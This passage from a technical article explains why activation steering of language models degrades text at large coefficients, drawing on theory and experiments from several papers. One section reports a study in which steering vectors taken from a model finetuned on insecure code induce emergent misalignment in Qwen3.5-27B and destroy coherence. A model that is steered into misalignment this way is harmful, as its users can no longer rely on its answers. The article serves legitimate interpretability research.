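Layer normalisation explains part of this. At a coefficient of 100, the vector already makes up nearly all of the next block's input at the positions it changes, so going from 100 to 2,000 can't do much more damage. But this doesn't explain why the wedding vector at 100 is worse than the anger vector at 2,000. The result also depends on what the later layers do with that input.

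The two vectors also cover different amounts of their prompts. "Anger" minus "Calm" changes two positions at the start of a prompt of about 18 tokens. The two wedding sentences both begin with "I", so their difference is zero there, but the rest of the vector seems to cover "went up to my friend and", six of the eight words in "I went up to my friend and said". At such large coefficients, the vector practically replaces whatever it covers, so the model loses most of the short prompt and very little of the long one.

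Swapping the two prompts would test this explanation. Chance may also have played a part, since the team published only one steered sample for each vector. The text at a coefficient of 2,000 is no angrier than one would expect after such a day, so a huge coefficient doesn't guarantee a strong effect.

### Why most words become more likely, then less likely

In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) analyse coefficients between these extremes using a much simpler model with no attention, feedforward blocks or normalisation. The model looks up a vector h for each context, multiplies it by a matrix to get a score for every token, and applies softmax. Steering adds cv to h, where v is the mean vector over contexts that show a concept minus the mean over contexts that don't.

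In their analysis, the researchers assume that each token belongs to exactly one concept, that each context contains tokens from only one concept, and that a token is more likely after contexts of its own concept than after others. They accept that real contexts mix concepts. They also assume that the model has learned the frequencies in its training data perfectly, which they consider a fair approximation because language models memorise much of their data.

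Under these assumptions, steering multiplies each token's probability by an exponential factor and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

p(token, steered) = p(token) e^(cM) / (the sum of p e^(cM) over all tokens)

M is a token's average log-probability after contexts that show the concept, minus its average after contexts that don't. Tokens of the target concept have a positive M. All other tokens ("off-target" in the paper) have an M of zero or below.

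Because of the rescaling, a token with a positive M doesn't always gain. As the coefficient rises, a token's probability changes at the rate

p × (M − average M)

where the average runs over all tokens, weighted by their current probabilities. Steering moves probability toward tokens with a high M, so the average keeps rising. A token gains as long as its own M is above the average, and loses once the average has overtaken it.

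The main theorem follows from this. As the coefficient grows, most tokens' probabilities rise to a single peak and then fall. The only exceptions are the tokens with the highest M, whose probabilities always rise, and those with the lowest M, whose probabilities always fall. Off-target tokens peak at lower coefficients than target tokens because the average exceeds their lower M sooner.

The paper illustrates its setting with a vocabulary of lower-case, upper-case and Greek letters. Suppose the next letter comes from the same alphabet as the context 90 per cent of the time, and from each of the other two 5 per cent. If we steer upper-case text toward lower case with a vector made from lower-case and upper-case contexts, M is 2.9 for lower-case letters, −2.9 for upper-case letters and 0 for Greek letters.

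At a coefficient of 0.5, upper and lower case have about 45 per cent each, and Greek peaks at 10.5 per cent, up from 5. At a coefficient of 1, lower case has 90 per cent and the other two have 5 per cent each, exactly as after lower-case text. At 2, lower case has 99.7 per cent, which is more than any text in the training data would justify.

### An example with three words

The same thing can happen among words that all suit the target. Suppose the prompt is "I hate you because you're", and only three next words are possible. With a coefficient of c, their scores before softmax are

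- "coward": 3 − c
- "wonderful": 1 + c
- "love": −2 + 2c

so their values of M are −1, 1 and 2. The numbers are invented, and "love" would not fit the grammar, which is part of the point.

| Coefficient | "coward" | "wonderful" | "love" | Average M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88% | 12% | under 1% | −0.75 |
| 1 | 47% | 47% | 6% | 0.13 |
| 2 | 9% | 67% | 24% | 1.06 |
| 4 | under 1% | 27% | 73% | 1.73 |
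| 8 | under 1% | 1% | 99% | 1.99 |

The probability of "wonderful" peaks at a coefficient of about 1.9, where the average M reaches 1. Steering still raises its score beyond that coefficient, but it loses probability to "love". At 8, the model almost always writes "love". If the vector shifts the scores the same way at the next position, the model writes "love" again, and the text becomes repetitive. The text breaks down because the word that steering favours most takes probability from the words needed to form a sentence.

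The sampler can make these gradual changes look sudden. In this example, the most likely word always has more than 30 per cent of the probability, so the sampler would always choose it under Turner and colleagues' strict cut-off. It would write "coward" at coefficients below 1, "wonderful" between 1 and 3, and "love" above 3. A sweep in steps of 2 or 3 could easily miss the range that works.

The range also depends on the prompt. Suppose another prompt makes "coward" more likely before steering, with a score of 6 − c. A coefficient of 2 then leaves "coward" at 67 per cent. "Wonderful" peaks at a coefficient of 2.9 and reaches only 42 per cent, because "love" is nearly as likely by then. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that, in general, the position of the peak depends on the context, and suggest adapting the coefficient to each prompt.

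### Why small coefficients cost little

The theory also covers the total probability of a concept's tokens. For the target concept, this total follows an S-shaped curve,

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(r + s(c)))

where r is the log-odds of the concept without steering, and s starts at zero and grows at a rate equal to the average M inside the concept minus the average outside it. That difference is always positive for the target concept, so its probability never falls. In the three-word example, the two kind words together rise from 12 per cent at a coefficient of 0 to 91 per cent at 2 and over 99.9 per cent at 4.

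A measure of how often the concept appears can keep improving after the text has started to repeat itself, so it can't show where the coefficient's usable range ends.

Other concepts behave in different ways. If a concept's tokens all have a lower M than everything else, its probability only falls. If a concept includes neither the highest nor the lowest values of M, its probability goes to zero at very large coefficients. (The paper's commentary describes it as returning to its unsteered value, but the theorem itself gives zero.)

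The third result concerns cross-entropy, which is the logarithm of perplexity. For small coefficients, steering adds about

½ V c²

to the cross-entropy over the training data, where V is the variance of M, averaged over contexts. There is no term proportional to c because a perfectly trained model already has the lowest possible loss, and any smooth curve is flat at its minimum.

The effect on the wanted words has no such flat stretch. In the three-word example, a coefficient of 0.1 raises the probability of "wonderful" by 2.2 percentage points and adds 0.0024 to the cross-entropy, while a coefficient of 0.2 raises it by 4.8 points and adds 0.0103. Doubling the coefficient therefore roughly doubles the effect and quadruples the damage, measured as added cross-entropy. Near zero, the effect grows in proportion to the coefficient while the damage is still tiny, which is probably the simplest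 explanation of why a usable range exists.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues conclude that steering always makes the model worse overall. The wedding vector's good results on wedding sentences are consistent with this, because their theorem concerns the average over all the training data. The theorem also assumes perfect training. A real model's loss could have a small slope at a coefficient of zero, in which case some vectors might improve its predictions slightly.

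### Where the growth stops

The scores grow without limit in the simplified model, but normalisation prevents this in a real transformer. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that as the coefficient grows, the final scores approach the scores the model would get by normalising the steering vector and applying the unembedding to it directly. Later blocks also add to the stream, but their inputs have a fixed length, so their additions stay bounded while cv keeps growing.

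In the limit of a large coefficient, the output doesn't depend on the prompt. The loss stops rising because the model makes the same prediction everywhere, and raising the coefficient further can't make that prediction much worse.

The proof requires the vector to be non-zero at every position. Most ActAdd demonstrations don't meet this condition because they add nothing at the last position. That fits the sample at a coefficient of 2,000, which still mentions being denied something. If the team had added the anger vector at every position with the same coefficient, the prompt should have made almost no difference to the output.

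### Tests on eleven models

Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested their predictions on eleven models, from a one-layer transformer with 9 million parameters to GPT-2-XL, Llama 2 7B and Qwen3 8B. They steered toward 12 concepts, including joy, evil, mathematics and medicine. For each concept, they usually computed the steering vector as the mean activation on 500 texts that showed the concept minus the mean on 500 texts that the model wrote from an empty prompt. In the main experiments, they added this vector at a middle layer, at every position of the prompt.

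As predicted, the next-token probabilities of most plotted tokens rose and then fell as the strength increased, though a few kept rising. At a strength of 200, the most likely tokens for joy included "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter", and those for mathematics included "algebra" and "Pythagorean".

But the researchers plotted only the eight tokens with the highest probability at a strength of 200. Any of these tokens that were unlikely at the start must have gained probability at some point. The plots are good evidence that favoured tokens displace one another, as "love" displaces "wonderful". They provide much less evidence about the rest of the vocabulary and can't show that off-target tokens peak first.

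Another prediction was that the tokens with the highest M would win at large coefficients. This generally held when the researchers steered at the final layer, but not at intermediate layers. The layers after the injection evidently change which tokens win, and the simplified model leaves those layers out.

To measure concept probability, the researchers generated 32 completions for each of 12 prompts at every strength and used a judge model to classify whether the concept was present. They instructed the judge to accept any related word, even in a sentence that made no sense. Most curves were roughly S-shaped, though in the appendix the researchers describe the agreement as only "more often true than false". Steering at early layers gave the most erratic results.

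There were two kinds of mismatch at other layers:

- Over some ranges of strength, a punctuation mark such as a hyphen or full stop became the most likely token, and the output degenerated without mentioning the concept.
- The evil vector in Gemma 3 1B produced an early rise in the score, then a dip. The judge had counted words like "cold" and "sad" as evil. A stricter set of instructions removed most of the early rise.

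The second mismatch is a fault of the measurement. The first is more interesting, because punctuation has no obvious connection with joy or evil.

The results best matched the predictions about cross-entropy. On a million tokens of web text, the loss rose as the steering strength moved away from zero in either direction, then levelled off at large strengths. For the evil vector, accuracy on the MMLU exam questions fell as the strength rose.

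### Activations that the later layers can't decode

*Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) attributes the breakdown to off-distribution activations, whereas in the simplified model the language model has only become too sure of one word. In the paper's account, a small push keeps the activation inside or close to the region that ordinary text produces, but a large push moves it outside, where the later layers decode it badly.

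To study this, they separate a model's preference between two opposite answers from its utility, meaning its ability to give a valid answer at all. For each question, they take a matched pair of answers, such as a favourable and an unfavourable restaurant review, and compute

preference = log [P(positive answer) / P(negative answer)]

utility = log [P(either answer) / (1 − P(either answer))]

In Gemma 2 9B steered at layer 20 and Qwen2.5-7B steered at layer 14, preference rose linearly at small coefficients, then bent away from the line and finally flattened. Utility was highest near a coefficient of zero, fell as the coefficient moved away from zero in either direction, and eventually levelled off too.

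To explain these curves, they assume a validity factor D(c), which is close to 1 for ordinary activations and shrinks as steering moves them away. Preference is then

(a c + b₁) D(c) + b₂

and utility is b₃ D(c) + b₄, where a and the four values of b are constants. The product c × D(c) can rise and fall even though c only rises. If D(c) = 1/(1 + c²/9), for example, the product is 0.9 at a coefficient of 1, 1.5 at 3, 1.2 at 6 and 0.7 at 12.

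The formulas fit the measurements very closely, accounting for 95 to 99 per cent of the variation for vectors made from mean differences. This is weaker support than it seems, because the curves are smooth and the formula for preference has as many as nine adjustable numbers, six of them inside D. The researchers also assume that activations move further from the normal region as the coefficient grows, but don't measure the distance.

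Their measure of utility can also fall while the text is still fine. It counts only the two chosen answers, so it drops whenever probability moves to a third answer, however good that answer is. In the three-word example, the combined probability of "coward" and "wonderful" falls from over 99 per cent without steering to 27 per cent at a coefficient of 4, only because "love" has gained.

The flattening of preference is harder to reconcile with the simplified model, where the log-odds of "wonderful" over "coward" are 2c − 2 and keep rising linearly with c. But normalisation alone would flatten the curve, because it limits the vector's share of a block's input. The off-distribution account is therefore only one possible explanation of the curves.

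### How to tell the two explanations apart

Both explanations could be true, and their relative importance could vary by layer. Steering after the last block would separate them most clearly, because only the final normalisation and the unembedding remain, so no later block can process the activation incorrectly. If the text breaks down at about the same relative strength as it does at a middle layer, competition between words is probably enough to explain the breakdown. If the text stays fluent at much higher relative strengths, the later blocks cause much of the damage seen when steering at the middle layer.

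Another test would compare two vectors at the same middle layer. Researchers could set their strengths so that both raise the target words equally, then measure how far each moves the activation from its normal region. The vector that moves it further should produce worse text if the off-distribution account is right, but distance should make no difference if only competition matters.

The broken text also contains clues to the cause. Competition should produce repeated words from the target concept, while badly decoded activations could produce almost anything. The evidence so far is mixed. The tokens that win at a strength of 200 mostly belong to the concept, which suggests competition. Punctuation sometimes takes over instead, which suggests another problem, although a steering vector may favour punctuation for reasons unrelated to its label. In the wedding text at a coefficient of 100,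 the model still mentions a wedding but splits "in" into two letters.

### From 313 coherent answers to 4

Coherence can disappear quickly in a recent model. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026), Cao, Lou and colleagues steered Qwen3.5-27B at its first 16 layers (0 to 15) together and asked it 313 questions from a safety benchmark. A judge model scored each answer for coherence from 0 to 100, and answers above 50 passed.

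| Strength | Answers that passed | Average coherence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 313 of 313 | 94.05 |
| 3 | 63 of 313 | 26.43 |
| 5 | 4 of 313 | 4.30 |

Cao and colleagues computed the vectors from two versions of a model, not from pairs of prompts. They finetuned a copy of the model on insecure computer code, ran the original and the copy on the same prompts, and averaged the differences between their activations at each layer. The numbers still help show how a model breaks when a constant vector is added to its activations, but they don't give a limit for ActAdd or CAA.

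A strength of 3 also has a different effect here, because the additions from 16 layers accumulate in the residual stream. In a control experiment, the researchers made vectors from a copy finetuned on secure code and added them at only four layers, 22 to 25, with the same strength of 3. All 313 answers passed. Strength alone is therefore a poor guide to the likely damage, though the control changed both the vectors and the layers, so it doesn't show which of them protected the text.

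The measurements are too few to show whether coherence falls suddenly or gradually between coefficients of 1 and 3, and Cao and colleagues don't claim a sharp transition. The judge's score also depends on whether an answer fits its question, so a fluent but irrelevant answer could fail.

The published failures, however, are not fluent. For one question, the answer at a strength of 3 begins with the same formatting marker four times, and the answer at 5 begins with markers that normally end a text. The repetition resembles that of "love" at a coefficient of 8, but here the steering was not aimed at the repeated item. The later layers may have been unable to decode the activations. But finetuning can also change how a model uses formatting, so the vectors themselves may have made the markers more likely.

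### What repairs reveal about the cause

If a change to the method keeps the text fluent without weakening the steering, it gives some indication of what was causing the damage.

One such change is to steer only as far as a target. Suppose a good value along the steering vector is 3, and two tokens in an answer have values of −1 and 4. Adding 4 to both moves the first to 3 but the second to 8. A method with a target moves the first to 3 and leaves the second alone. The selective methods that Herbster and colleagues tested work this way, which may be why they worked across a wider range of layers and strengths.

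Their success doesn't show why overshooting is harmful, because a target should help under either of two explanations. A value of 8 may lie outside the region that the later layers can decode, but it would also give the most favoured words too large an advantage.

Xu and colleagues still add a constant vector but train it to do less damage. Their training objective makes both answers in each pair more likely, which protects utility. It also makes the preferred answer more likely than the other, until the gap reaches a set margin. They tested the vectors on ten concepts from AxBench, using a concept score and a combined score that also covers fluency and instruction following. Both scores range from 0 to 2.

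| Vector in Gemma 2 9B | Concept | Combined |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Mean difference | 1.16 | 1.06 |
| Trained with an earlier objective (RePS) | 1.70 | 1.56 |
| Trained with the new objective | 1.85 | 1.65 |

Expressing a concept more strongly therefore doesn't have to make the answer worse overall. Most of the improvement comes from training the vector at all, and the new objective adds a little. In Qwen2.5-7B, the new objective's combined score was only 0.01 higher than the earlier one's.

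Xu and colleagues designed the objective with the off-distribution account in mind, but the objective's success is not strong evidence for that account. The training rewards the model for keeping both answers likely, so it would also select a vector that doesn't give a few words an overwhelming advantage. To support their explanation, they would need to show that the trained vectors leave activations closer to those of ordinary text than equally effective mean-difference vectors do.

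The three safeguards that Eshraghi and colleagues used could also help to separate the explanations. Two limit the activations and the third penalises repeated words. Together they lowered perplexity, but that result doesn't show how much each contributed. If the penalty caused most of the drop, competition between words would be the more likely cause of the damage. If the limits did, the damage must begin before the model chooses a word, although these limits also reduce the competition.

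A more direct repair would return the steered activation to the normal region while keeping as much of the steering as possible. A diffusion model could in principle do this if it were trained to remove noise from activations until they look typical of ordinary text. After adding the steering vector, a researcher could use the model to replace the result with a similar but more typical activation, then run the remaining layers as usual.

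Better fluency would support the off-distribution account only if the concept stayed equally strong. Making an activation more typical may also undo part of the steering, as a smaller coefficient would. The repaired version should therefore be compared with plain steering at the coefficient that expresses the concept equally strongly.
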